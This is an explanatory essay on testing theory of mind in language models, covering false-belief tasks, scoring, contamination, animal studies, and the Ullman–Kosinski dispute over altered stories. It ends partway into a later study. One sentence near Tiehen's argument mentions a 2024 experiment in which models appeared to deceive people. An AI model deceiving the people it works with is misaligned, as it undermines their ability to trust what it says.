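# Testing theory of mind in AI systems with unfamiliar social situations

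## What theory of mind is and how AI systems are tested for it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence their behaviour. A person uses it when she sees a colleague waiting outside the wrong meeting room, guesses that he missed the message about the change and goes to fetch him. Psychologists first looked for the ability in apes and young children. More recently, especially since 2023, researchers have looked for it in large language models, which power chatbots and learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing writing.

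The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They said an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states" to itself and to others. These states include purpose, knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking. They chose the word "theory" because mental states are inferred rather than directly observed, and because the inferences can be used to predict what others will do.

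Premack and Woodruff showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah short films of an actor trying to reach bananas that hung too high or lay outside a cage. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and was correct on 21 of 24 trials. Every film contained every kind of object, so Sarah could not succeed by matching the sticks and boxes in a photograph to those on the screen. The researchers acknowledged that the experiment could not settle whether she attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the actor or only recognised a familiar sequence and picked its ending.

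### The two classic false-belief tasks

Sarah's actor had no false beliefs. When people know the truth, an observer who knows what they want can usually predict their next move from the facts, without considering their beliefs. A false-belief task rules this out because the test-taker must predict what someone will think or do when that person holds a belief the test-taker knows is wrong.

The better-known version is the unexpected-transfer task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. Most people know it from a 1985 variant with two girls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, even though the marble is now in the box.

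That answer means little without control questions. The tester also asks where the marble is now, because a child who never noticed the move would also say "basket" and be right about Sally by accident. A second control asks where the marble was at the start. A child who has forgotten this may fail the main question even if they understand what Sally believes. A third, the true-belief control, is a matched story in which Sally watches Anne move the marble and will therefore look in the box. A child who names the first location out of habit will get this one wrong.

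The unexpected-contents task uses a misleading container instead of a moved object. In the original form, an experimenter shows a three-year-old a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, asks what is in it, and then reveals that it holds pencils. In one version, the experimenter then asks what the child had thought was inside before the tube was opened, and younger children typically fail to acknowledge their earlier mistake (Bloom and German, 2000). *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) later analysed the original task as a problem of memory. In versions for language models, the question is usually about another person. A character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and reads the label, and the model must say what she thinks the bag contains. The reality question ("what is in the bag?") checks that the model has registered the popcorn. In the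 true-belief control, the character has already looked inside, so repeating the label gives the wrong answer.

Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, tested three simpler explanations for why young children fail such tasks: they forget essential facts, they do not know what one would normally expect to find, or they misunderstand the question. Younger three-year-olds still failed when they remembered the facts and the experimenters had made the expectations more explicit and tried to prevent misunderstandings. Psychologists commonly say that children begin to pass the standard tasks at around age four.

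Both tasks can also test beliefs about other people's beliefs. The order of a belief is the number of nested mental states in it. Suppose that Sally, on her way out, sees Anne move the marble through the window, and that Anne does not notice her. "Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question, and the answer is now the box. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order, and the answer is the basket. People find long chains hard to follow. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps of embedding were enough to make humans uncomfortable, and some tests for language models now go up to the fourth order.

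### Putting a story to a model and scoring the answer

A language model gets the story as text, followed by a question and, in the multiple-choice form, a list of options. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) used this form in *CogToM*, a test of 8,513 questions across 46 kinds of task, most of them adapted from psychology. Their prompt lists four options and tells the model to choose the most correct one without explanation, giving only its letter in double square brackets. Because a model may favour options in a certain position, such as the first, they asked each question five times with the options in a different order and averaged the results. Random guessing would score about 25 percent.

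Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark and leave little to the marker's judgement. But a correct letter doesn't show how the model arrived at it, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*.

Free answers give the marker more evidence to judge. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) asked each model first about the true state of affairs in a story and then about a character's belief. They also looked for the reasoning behind the answer. Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer, often give this unasked, and the researchers asked a follow-up question when a model did not. A right answer with right reasoning earned two points. Reasoning that came close earned one point, as did a model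 that changed its mind when asked why, and wrong reasoning earned none. Marking answers this way requires judgement, and some researchers have left it to another language model. Chen and colleagues observe that the marks may then depend on how good that model's own theory of mind is.

Tests also differ in what counts as a pass. The simplest measure is single-run accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right when each is asked once. Story accuracy, which dates from a 2019 set of machine-generated stories called ToMi, is stricter. It counts a story only if the model answers every question about it correctly, including the control questions. All-runs success, written Pass^k, is the share of tasks a model solves in every one of k attempts, whereas the more lenient pass@k requires at least one success.

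The gap between these measures can be very large. If a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task five times out of five is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. Its chance of solving it at least once is above 99.99 percent. Real attempts are seldom independent, though. A model that always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth scores 90 percent on all three measures. The two models have the same average, but Pass^k distinguishes the one that solves most tasks every time from the one that solves every task most of the time.

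### Contamination and shortcuts

Contamination and shortcuts affect every score of this kind. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close variants of them. A shortcut is a surface pattern that lets a model answer correctly without reasoning about anyone's mental state. The two overlap because a model trained on many similar stories can easily learn the patterns they share, but a shortcut can also work on a story that nobody has published.

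Psychologists were debating shortcuts in theory of mind tests long before language models existed. The best-known proposed shortcut is "perceptual access reasoning", the rule that people who saw what happened will get things right and people who missed something will get them wrong. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* applies the rule to an object that someone moves from place A to place B. If the owner was watching, the child predicts that the owner will search at B. If the owner was out of the room, the child predicts a mistake, which must mean A because there are only two places. The child makes both predictions without considering the owner's beliefs. A child using this rule passes the Sally-Anne task and the simple true-belief control, but fails if Sally watches the move, leaves briefly and returns. Because Sally missed part of the scene, the child predicts that she will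 make a mistake, although she knows where the marble is.

Whether children use this rule is still in dispute. Once they master false-belief tasks, many begin to fail true-belief ones, as would be expected if they used the rule. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, compare this explanation with another, that the true-belief question is so trivial that it confuses children. In the most telling condition, the story had two characters, one mistaken and one not, so there was a reason to ask the question. A child relying on the rule should have got only half the answers right. Children who had passed a false-belief screening test got at least 75 percent of the true-belief questions right at every age, according to Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*. The psychologist William Fabricius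 objects that the four-and-a-half-year-olds as a group did no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko reply that his figure includes children who had failed the screening, though they concede that their analysis of this condition was formally exploratory.

With language models the difficulty is worse, first of all because of what they have read. A four-year-old has not studied developmental psychology. A model's training text may well include the Sally-Anne story in dozens of versions, with the answer and a discussion of why it is the answer. De Haan and colleagues found models remarking in their written reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test. (They doubt that such recognition explains everything, because the models had improved on other kinds of social test as well.)

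New tests also become familiar, because companies keep updating their models on fresh material that includes test items. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) call this "training away" and argue that it can make a model look more sophisticated without changing how it computes its answers. They do not measure this effect, and outsiders can rarely check for it because they cannot see the training data. Hu and colleagues compare the situation to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises itself by touching the dot. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever it detects red, but nobody would conclude that the robot had recognised itself.

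True-belief controls are therefore as useful with models as with children. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores from a 2025 study in which OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, answered questions on a paraphrased version of the ToMi stories. The model averaged 64 percent at both its low-effort and high-effort settings. At low effort, it scored 62.5 percent on false-belief questions and 65.5 percent on true-belief questions. At high effort, it scored 99.5 percent on false-belief questions and 28.5 percent on true-belief questions. On a test with only false-belief questions, the model would have appeared nearly perfect at high effort. A fixed tendency to treat characters as mistaken would produce the high-effort pattern, though the scores alone are not enough to establish that this happened.

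### Six ways for a situation to be unfamiliar

The obvious remedy is to test models on situations that are new to them. A situation can be unfamiliar in at least six ways, and the Sally-Anne story can serve as the starting point for all of them.

- New wording: the same girls, marble, basket and box, with every sentence paraphrased.
- New content: a night nurse moves a vial from one refrigerator to another while the pharmacist is at lunch.
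- New structure of events: the containers are made of glass, so Sally can see the marble as soon as she walks in.
- New form of question: instead of where Sally will look, the tester asks whether it was sensible of her to open the basket.
- New partner: the model itself plays a hiding game, against a player whose strategy it has never encountered.
- New rules or world: the game is one that the tester has just invented, in which players must spend a turn to find out what the others have seen.

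The first four kinds can be presented as written stories with questions. A new partner usually requires more, because the model has to adapt its actions to someone else as well as report what that person thinks.

A test can be new in one of these ways and familiar in all the others. The nurse and the vial have probably never appeared in print together, but the events follow the same sequence as in Sally's story, so a model that has learned the pattern only needs to fill in the nouns. De Haan and colleagues used three Sally-Anne stories at each order of belief, two of them modified from the original, and they acknowledge that a model could still have reached the answers through the structure all three share. A claim that a test is "novel" or "uncontaminated" is therefore incomplete unless we know which of the six things its makers changed.

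Current models make almost no mistakes on the familiar versions. In January 2026 results from de Haan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude all had perfect scores on both the first-order and second-order Sally-Anne stories, Claude even with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. xAI's smaller Grok 3 mini was perfect at the first order but scored 0.67 at the second, because it credited one character with what another knew. The sample was very small, with three stories per order, but a much larger test by Tong and colleagues found similar results. On the kinds of task used in earlier language-model tests, including the two classic ones, average accuracy on individual questions clustered between 90 and 100 percent, even though the 22 models tested included several weak ones from 2023.

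## Why theory of mind is said to require coping with the unexpected

Many researchers think having a theory of mind means more than giving the right answers, so near-perfect scores on familiar stories don't settle whether a system has one. They argue from the word "theory". A theory uses general principles to connect unobservable things with observable ones, and general principles also apply to new cases. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) draw on a 1997 book by the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, where they describe theory of mind as a unified set of principles in the form of a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. Such a model should be coherent, abstract and consistent, and it should still work outside the data it came from.

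Suppose Sally's brother phones her while she is out and tells her, as a joke, that the marble is in the teapot. Few people have come across this version of the story, but most would predict that Sally will look in the teapot if she trusts him. They need only two principles: people act on their beliefs to get what they want, and they tend to believe those they trust. Someone who had only learned the rule "people look for things where they left them" would predict the basket. That person could add a rule about phone calls, but it would fail if the caller was a known liar, and they would then need another. In the ordinary Sally-Anne story, the rule and the two principles lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one someone used.

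In the paper that introduced the term "theory of mind", Premack and Woodruff argued that expectations in highly familiar situations come from existing associations, while those in novel situations come from theories. The same animal could therefore use both, and a test would be informative only if it differed appreciably from the animal's past experience. They said they would be "relatively unimpressed" if Sarah, their chimpanzee, had watched adults succeed and children fail at lighting a heater and then chose photographs that matched, since she would only be matching pictures to memories.

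Premack and Woodruff's model for this was language. People understand and produce sentences with structures they have never heard before, and the two researchers thought that only rules for generating sentences could explain this, not similarity to old sentences. They admitted that nobody could describe social situations as exactly as linguists describe sentences, so similarity to familiar situations might still explain how individuals handle new ones.

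### Rules about behaviour in the animal debate

The main dispute in research on animals became whether simpler explanations could account for behaviour that suggests theory of mind. In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes reviewed two decades of work on apes and monkeys and concluded that chance, associative learning or inferences about visible things could explain every supposed sign of theory of mind. She illustrated the difference with two chimpanzees, Al and Bert. Al may notice that it is daylight, that Bert's eyes are open and that nothing stands between Bert and a predator. If Al has a theory of mind, he takes these facts as evidence that Bert sees the predator, which explains to him why Bert runs. Without a theory of mind, Al can still learn that animals in Bert's position tend to run.

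Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, turned this into a general objection. They thought chimpanzees probably form abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what others will do next. The question is whether chimpanzees also think about what others see, want or know.

In one experiment, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee were on opposite sides of a room, with food hidden in one of two cups between them. The subordinate approached the food more often when the dominant had not seen anyone hide it. The subordinate may have been reasoning about what the dominant knew, but it could do just as well with the rule "don't go after food if that dominant was present and facing it". The rule also covers a control condition in which researchers replaced a dominant who had watched the hiding with one who had not, because the newcomer was not present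 during the hiding.

Povinelli and Vonk argued that more ingenious controls would not help. An animal can only work out what another has seen from something visible, such as the direction of its face, and an animal following a rule can always use the same cue. "Control will chase control with no end in sight," they wrote. They added that the most natural situations are the least informative, because evolution or experience is most likely to have supplied a special rule for them. An experiment could avoid the problem only if the animal had no chance to learn how others behave when the cue is present.

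### The goggles test

Heyes had already designed an experiment of this kind, building on earlier suggestions. A chimpanzee would first try on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. One pair would be opaque and the other would let light through, but from a distance they would differ only in rim colour. Half the animals would have opaque red goggles and half opaque blue ones, and none would ever see anyone else wearing either pair.

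The chimpanzee would then learn a task in which one trainer leaves the room and another stays while a third person hides food in one of four containers. Each trainer would then point to a container, and the chimpanzee would get the food if it chose the container that the trainer who stayed pointed to. In the crucial trials, both trainers would stay but wear different goggles. The experimenters would not consistently reward either choice, so the chimpanzee could not learn the answer during the test. If it followed the trainer in the see-through goggles, the best explanation would be that it had used its own experience to work out who could see.

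Povinelli and Vonk proposed a simpler version with two buckets. A chimpanzee would find that a red bucket over her head left her in darkness, while she could see through a blue one. She would then have to choose which of two people wearing these buckets to beg from. They set two conditions for any such test: the cue must be arbitrary, and the animal must never have seen others behave in connection with it. An earlier experiment with ordinary buckets had not met the second condition. (The chimpanzees had shown no preference for the person who could see them anyway.)

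Researchers have since run several versions. Chimpanzees did not preferentially beg from a person in a see-through mask. When they had to compete for food, however, they stole from behind an opaque screen rather than an identical-looking one they had seen through. In another study, some 18-month-old infants wore an opaque blindfold and others wore a trick blindfold they could see through. They then watched an actor put on a blindfold before someone removed a toy. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards the place where the actor would wrongly expect to find the toy.

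In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) combined the idea with eye-tracking. They showed 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a cloth barrier on wheels. For 23 of the apes, the cloth was opaque. For the other 24, it was a mesh that looked the same from afar but was see-through up close. An experimenter spent about five minutes showing each ape objects beside and behind its barrier.

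On a later day, all the apes watched the same video. An ape-like character called Kong hid an object in one of two boxes while a human actor watched. While the actor hid behind the barrier, Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the actor came back, he reached out between the two boxes for six seconds, and the researchers recorded where the apes looked. An ape that had found the barrier opaque should expect him to search the first box, while an ape that had seen through it should expect him to know that the object was gone.

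For each ape, the researchers calculated a score of (T − D) / (T + D), where T is the time the ape spent looking at the first box and D is the time it spent looking at the second. An ape that looked at the first box for two seconds and the second for one would score about 0.33. The opaque group scored significantly higher than the see-through group (p = 0.033) and significantly above zero. The see-through group did not differ from chance. Both groups had seen the same footage, and neither had seen anyone else use such a barrier, so the difference had to come from the apes' own experience of the barrier.

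The result is suggestive but not strong. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during those six seconds, and the direction of their first look did not differ between the groups. Attempts to repeat the underlying task with human infants and adults had often failed when they used this sequence of events, although Kano and colleagues had previously found the same effect in apes.

Some philosophers also think a rule could explain the apes' behavior even in this test. An ape might learn from its own experience that the mesh does not block a line of sight, then apply an old rule about how others behave when their line of sight is clear. Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment does not exclude this. They argue that it does exclude the original rule, that others search where they last saw something, because that rule gives only one prediction for a given video and the apes made two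 different predictions about the same video.

### Lookup tables and language models

The false-belief task began as an attempt to address a related problem, which is that an observer can often predict behaviour from the facts alone. In *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), one of the responses to Premack and Woodruff, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for testing cases in which someone is wrong. His example was a Punch and Judy show in which children squeal with delight as Punch prepares to throw a box over a cliff, because they know he thinks Judy is still inside. A false belief makes behaviour unexpected to anyone who considers only the facts.

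Someone who has seen a show before can predict the characters' behaviour from memory. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of this, a machine that stores a list of every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way and returns the next line. It would converse as well as the people who compiled the list, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

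No physical machine could store such a list. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10^150 possible strings of 50 words. If just one in 10^50 of them made sense, that would still leave 10^100, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. New questions are therefore useful for testing real systems, which can memorise only a limited number of cases and must handle the rest some other way. They would not expose Block's machine, because its list has no gaps.

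Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, applied this reasoning to language models after small changes to the classic stories made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fail them. He compares this to a machine that is said to have learned to multiply. It answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be about 99 percent, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it had almost mastered multiplication. The single failure suggests that it had memorised the easy answers, because someone who knows the method can use it on larger numbers.

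Ullman was responding to the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had argued that if language models pass the standard tests, either they have a theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman thinks one can reject both options. Children encounter orders of magnitude less language than a model does, and we have reason to think that they are built differently, so passing a test can be good evidence of theory of mind in a child but poor evidence of it in a model. People routinely take the source of a behavior into account in this way. It would be rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but nobody feels obliged to respond to a recording of the same words set off by a motion detector.

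Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about whether language models have a theory of mind comes from two different definitions of it. Under behaviour-matching, a model has a theory of mind if its answers match those that people give. Under computation-matching, it must also reach its answers by the same kind of computation that people use. Most of the favourable evidence concerns matching answers, while researchers who report failures usually want to show that the computation is different, so both sides can be right. Hu and colleagues prefer computation-matching, the stricter standard, because nobody could list all the behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, just as nobody could list every multiplication.

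They do not claim to know what the human computation is, but they describe one leading candidate, known as inverse planning. The observer assumes that people choose sensible ways to get what they want, given what they believe, and then reasons backwards from the action. In the language of probability:

P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

Say a man walks past a nearby café to one farther away. That would be odd if he liked both equally and thought both were open. It makes sense if he prefers the second or believes the first is closed, so both explanations become more likely. The same formula applies to a man who walks past a bus stop or a dentist, even if the observer has never seen anyone do so.

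However, requiring a system to match people may be too strict. A system could have a general, causal theory of other minds that differs from the human one, so Muchovej and colleagues look for a coherent theory whether or not it resembles ours. For some purposes, the computation hardly matters. Hu and colleagues accept that the developers of a product that could harm its users may simply want it to behave well in any situation, however complicated.

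In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), the philosopher Justin Tiehen goes much further and argues that standard language models cannot have a theory of mind at all. He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that two things go together and knowing what would happen if someone intervened. For example, church records from Murcia, Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71 percent more likely on days when the local church had held prayers for it within the past month. The likely reason is that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. Someone who knew only the correlation might pray for rain to get tomorrow's softball game cancelled, but praying probably would not make it rain.

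Pearl holds that no system can learn causes from correlations alone, because different causal stories fit the same correlations. A system has to start with some causal assumptions, and in his view standard language models have none. Tiehen adds that theory of mind is a causal theory in which beliefs and desires cause actions, so if models cannot understand causes, they cannot have such a theory. He explains their good test scores by pointing out that the words for mental states are visible even though the states themselves are not. A model can learn how "pain" goes with "crying" without ever having to infer that somebody is in pain.

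The argument depends heavily on Pearl's view of these models, which Tiehen acknowledges is controversial. Text records things that happened together, but it also contains reports of experiments, instructions, and people's explanations of why others did what they did, so a system trained on it may have more than correlations to learn from. Tiehen also argues that a model with a theory of mind would use it constantly, to lie, plead or threaten in pursuit of its goals, and that there is little sign of this. But the two incidents he examines most closely date from 2023, and he grants that a 2024 experiment in which models appeared to deceive people deserves further research.

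His argument does help explain why unfamiliar situations matter. A correlation holds as long as the circumstances that produced it stay the same. In most stories, someone who reads a label on a bag believes it. If she filled the bag herself, that correlation fails, and a system can get the right answer only by understanding why people believe labels. Cuzzolin (2026) reports in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that Aru and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on deep learning and theory of mind, recommended studying theory of mind in complex, open-ended environments so that systems could not rely on shortcuts. Such environments keep producing new combinations of circumstances, and a shortcut that works in one combination may fail in the next.

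### What a pass or a failure is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference novelty can make. Suppose some systems are belief-reasoners, which work out what people believe, and others are rule-users, which rely on learned patterns. If both kinds pass a familiar test item 95 percent of the time, a pass is equally likely from either, so even a hundred passes can't help us determine which kind we are testing.

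Now suppose that belief-reasoners pass a new item 90 percent of the time and rule-users 30 percent. A pass then favours belief-reasoning three to one. If we had thought the two possibilities equally likely, we should now put the chance of belief-reasoning at 75 percent. A failure is stronger evidence, because rule-users fail 70 percent of the time and belief-reasoners only 10 percent, which favours rules seven to one. This illustrates Ullman's point about multiplication, that one failure on a new item can outweigh any number of passes on familiar ones.

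Several new items provide stronger evidence than one, but only if they are new in different ways. If each pass favours belief-reasoning by three to one, three independent passes would favour it by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to one. But if all three items follow the same template, a rule that happens to fit one will probably fit the others, so the second and third passes will add little evidence.

### Objections to novelty as a test

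People also rely on shallow rules. Most of us expect the person behind a counter to serve us, and we give no thought to her beliefs. Povinelli and Vonk themselves suspected that people rely on categories of behaviour in much, if not most, of their social life, and Andrews (2005) describes researchers who think that humans, like chimpanzees, use such categories to predict behaviour rather than reasoning about beliefs and desires. In a commentary on Heyes's article, the psychologist William Baum wondered whether research on children and adults would survive the scrutiny she had applied to research on apes. People also make mistakes when test stories become unusual. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which participants did worse on altered versions of the classic tasks.

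If ordinary people fail too, a model's failure can't show that it lacks an ability they have. The remedy is to give people the same items instead of assuming they would get everything right. In the invented example, if belief-reasoners passed only 60 percent of the new items, a failure would favour rules over belief reasoning by less than two to one. In the 2024 experiment, the models still did significantly worse than the people. The argument also requires only that people can reason about beliefs when their habits fail, not that they reason this way all the time.

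A deeper objection is that rules can also generalise. The line-of-sight rule covers barriers that an ape has never seen, and a longer list of such rules would cover more situations. Zawidzki (2013), commenting on a proposal by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly, calls the choice between a full theory of mind and mere generalisation about behaviour "a false alternative". Butterfill and Apperly describe a minimal system that records where someone last encountered an object. That record is enough to predict where she will search, even if the object has since moved. But the system should fail when she is mistaken about what an object is, and Kano and colleagues suggest testing apes on such cases.

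Language models make this objection harder to dismiss. Premack and Woodruff believed that generalising from examples could never account for new sentence structures. Models now routinely produce such sentences after learning from examples, without being given a grammar. Either they have learned something like a grammar, or generalisation is more powerful than Premack and Woodruff thought. Cuzzolin raises a similar question about theory of mind. He suggests that its great advantage is in predicting rare behaviour, but notes that theories, unless they are innate, also seem to come from observation. This leaves unclear how they could predict behaviour beyond what has been observed.

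One answer is that someone with a theory can recombine what she has learned. If she understands separately how seeing, hearing from others and reading labels affect belief, she can handle a story that involves all three, even if she has never seen them combined. Someone who relies on rules needs a rule for that combination. Ten features that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations. A set of rules that gave the right answer for all of them without storing each one would do much of what we want a theory to do, and the dispute would be largely about whether to call it a theory. Testing a system on new situations cannot prove that it uses a theory, but it can eliminate the simpler sets of rules one by one.

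It is also hard to know whether a situation is new. Kano and colleagues could choose fabrics that their apes did not usually see, but a language model's training data may contain the test material, and publishing a test can make this problem worse. For this reason, Ullman declined to provide a systematic way of generating variations, and he apologised in a footnote for probably having spoiled his own examples. Povinelli and Henley (2020) make the more basic complaint that researchers studying animal reasoning assume a task is similar enough to past experience for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough to require higher-order reasoning. They argue that researchers have no principled way to identify that balance.

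Uncertainty about whether an item is new weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that our new item was in the training data, and that both kinds of system would pass it 95 percent of the time if it was. Belief-reasoners would then pass 92.5 percent of the time overall and rule-users 62.5 percent, so a pass would favour belief-reasoning by only about one and a half to one, while a failure would still favour rules by five to one. Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models that nobody can secretly update, so that a published test can't later be trained into the same model. This doesn't show what the model was trained on before its release.

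Failures can also be hard to interpret, because they may have nothing to do with understanding minds. If a model predicts that someone will not notice a marble in a glass box, it may have misunderstood her beliefs, or it may have failed to work out that glass is transparent. Ullman acknowledges that some of the mistakes he found could reflect poor understanding of a scene or of spatial relations. Animal researchers have met the same problem. Chimpanzees learned to follow a person who had seen where food was hidden, while rhesus monkeys did not. But Heyes noted that in the monkey experiment this person walked around the room before the monkeys chose, so the monkeys may have found it harder to remember who had stayed while the food was hidden.

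Extra demands like these make a failure weaker evidence without weakening the evidence from a pass. Suppose the new item also requires a step of spatial reasoning that both kinds of system get right half the time, and that a mistake there always leads to a wrong answer. Belief-reasoners now pass 45 percent of the time and rule-users 15 percent, so a pass still favours belief-reasoning three to one. But a failure favours rules by only about one and a half to one, down from seven to one. Hu and colleagues therefore ask test designers to state what else each item requires and to test those abilities separately. A model that gets the glass box wrong should also be asked a question that doesn't involve beliefs, such as whether a marble is visible through glass.

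## Tests that change a familiar story

A simple way to make a test unfamiliar is to change one detail of a well-known story, as with the marble in the glass box. Some changes, such as replacing the marble with a vial, leave the right answer the same, while others reverse it. A model that has learned little more than the outline of the Sally-Anne story will keep giving the old answer even when the change makes it wrong.

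Researchers argued about such changes mostly in 2023 and 2024, based on tests of models that are now long out of date. But newer tests still use the same stories, and the 2026 results are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

### Forty tasks and eight changes

The exchange began in February 2023 with the first version of Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), which tested language models on 40 new false-belief tasks, half about misleading containers and half about moved objects. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks in August 2021. The models' training data dated from before September 2021, so the exact stories are unlikely to have been in it. The models answered by supplying the next word of a sentence such as "She believes that the bag is full of". OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 90 percent of the tasks, and Kosinski compared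 its performance to that of nine-year-old children.

In that first version, every story was about someone who was mistaken, and there were no true-belief controls.

Ullman took two of the stories and changed each in four ways. In one, a woman called Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, which has the same plot as the Sally-Anne story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box. After each of the eight changes, GPT-3.5 favoured the answer that would have been right in the original story.

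| Change | What is different | Sensible answer | GPT-3.5's probability for the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent bag | The bag is clear plastic | Popcorn | 95% |
| Unreadable label | Sam cannot read | She doesn't know | 98% |
| Trusted testimony | A friend Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Late label | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
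| Transparent containers | The cat moves between see-through containers | The new one | 94% |
| "On" for "in" | The cat sits on top of the basket, then the box | The box | 97% |
| Trusted communication | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The box | 97% |
| The other person | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The box | 99% |

Ullman's first change to the story was to add that the bag of popcorn, which is labelled "chocolate", "is made of transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside". Sam still reads the label, but she can see the popcorn as she does so, which gives her good reason to think the label is wrong. GPT-3.5 nevertheless predicted that she would believe the bag was full of chocolate.

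The model's answer changed to "popcorn", by 58 percent to 36, when the sentence to complete said that Sam was delighted to find the bag because she loves eating what is in it. Both sentences depend on what Sam thinks she has found, so a model that tracked her belief consistently should have given the same answer to both. Ullman had originally reported "chocolate" for both questions. He later traced the difference to an extra space in his original prompt, which had changed the second answer to "chocolate".

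Some of the eight changes are better tests than others. If Sam can neither read the label nor see inside the bag, she has no more reason to think it contains popcorn than chocolate, so a test that accepts only those two words has no right answer. The versions with transparent containers require some knowledge of how glass and plastic behave. The question about Mark is the clearest test because the story hardly changes and Mark obviously knows where he put the cat. Ullman suspected that a model exposed to many Sally-Anne stories might have learned to predict that people look where the object isn't. The model put a 99 percent probability on Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, but only 54 percent on his looking there.

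### Kosinski's controls and his reply

Kosinski revised the tasks during 2023 and gave each false-belief story three true-belief controls. In the popcorn controls, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, or the label is correct, or her cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains and she believes him. In the cat controls, John watches the move, or hears about it by phone, or Mark puts the cat back where it was. Kosinski also reversed all four versions, so that the bag contained chocolate with a "popcorn" label, or the cat started in the box. Each task then had eight stories, each with a question about the facts and a question about the character's belief. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly.

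This is a demanding standard. A model that answered each question correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about 19 percent of the tasks (0.9^16). To solve 75 percent, it would need to answer each question correctly about 98 percent of the time.

GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 percent to 60 after Kosinski corrected the stories, and to 20 after he added the controls. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95 percent to 75, solving 90 percent of the container tasks and 60 percent of the moved-object tasks. Kosinski put GPT-4's overall score on a par with six-year-olds, based on a review of 178 studies of children. However, those studies typically scored children more leniently, so we can't tell from the comparison how many six-year-olds would get all 16 questions right.

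Kosinski also followed GPT-4's answers as a story unfolded, resetting the model and adding one sentence each time. After reading only that the bag was full of popcorn, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would tell a friend she had found popcorn. Its prediction moved to chocolate as the story added that the bag was labeled as chocolate and then that Sam did not look inside. Throughout, it still answered that the bag contained popcorn. A model that repeated the most recent food word, or always assumed a mistake, would not produce this pattern.

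In reply to Ullman, Kosinski argued that changing two tasks out of 40 could not show how often a model fails. He also compared failures on the tasks with transparent containers to poor children getting an intelligence-test question wrong because they had never heard of a regatta.

Despite the swan argument, Ullman's multiplication example remains an objection to the claim that a model has a general method for working out beliefs. The swan argument better supports the more modest claim that some of the model's successes came from tracking what people believe. Kosinski leaned towards the modest claim. He listed memory, surface patterns and belief tracking as possible explanations, and thought the first two probably accounted for some of the answers.

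### The changes on a larger scale

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, measured the failure rates that Kosinski had asked for. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended hints from its owner.) They applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's 40 original stories. One author wrote each new version and another checked it. The resulting set had 183 examples, including the originals and some true-belief controls.

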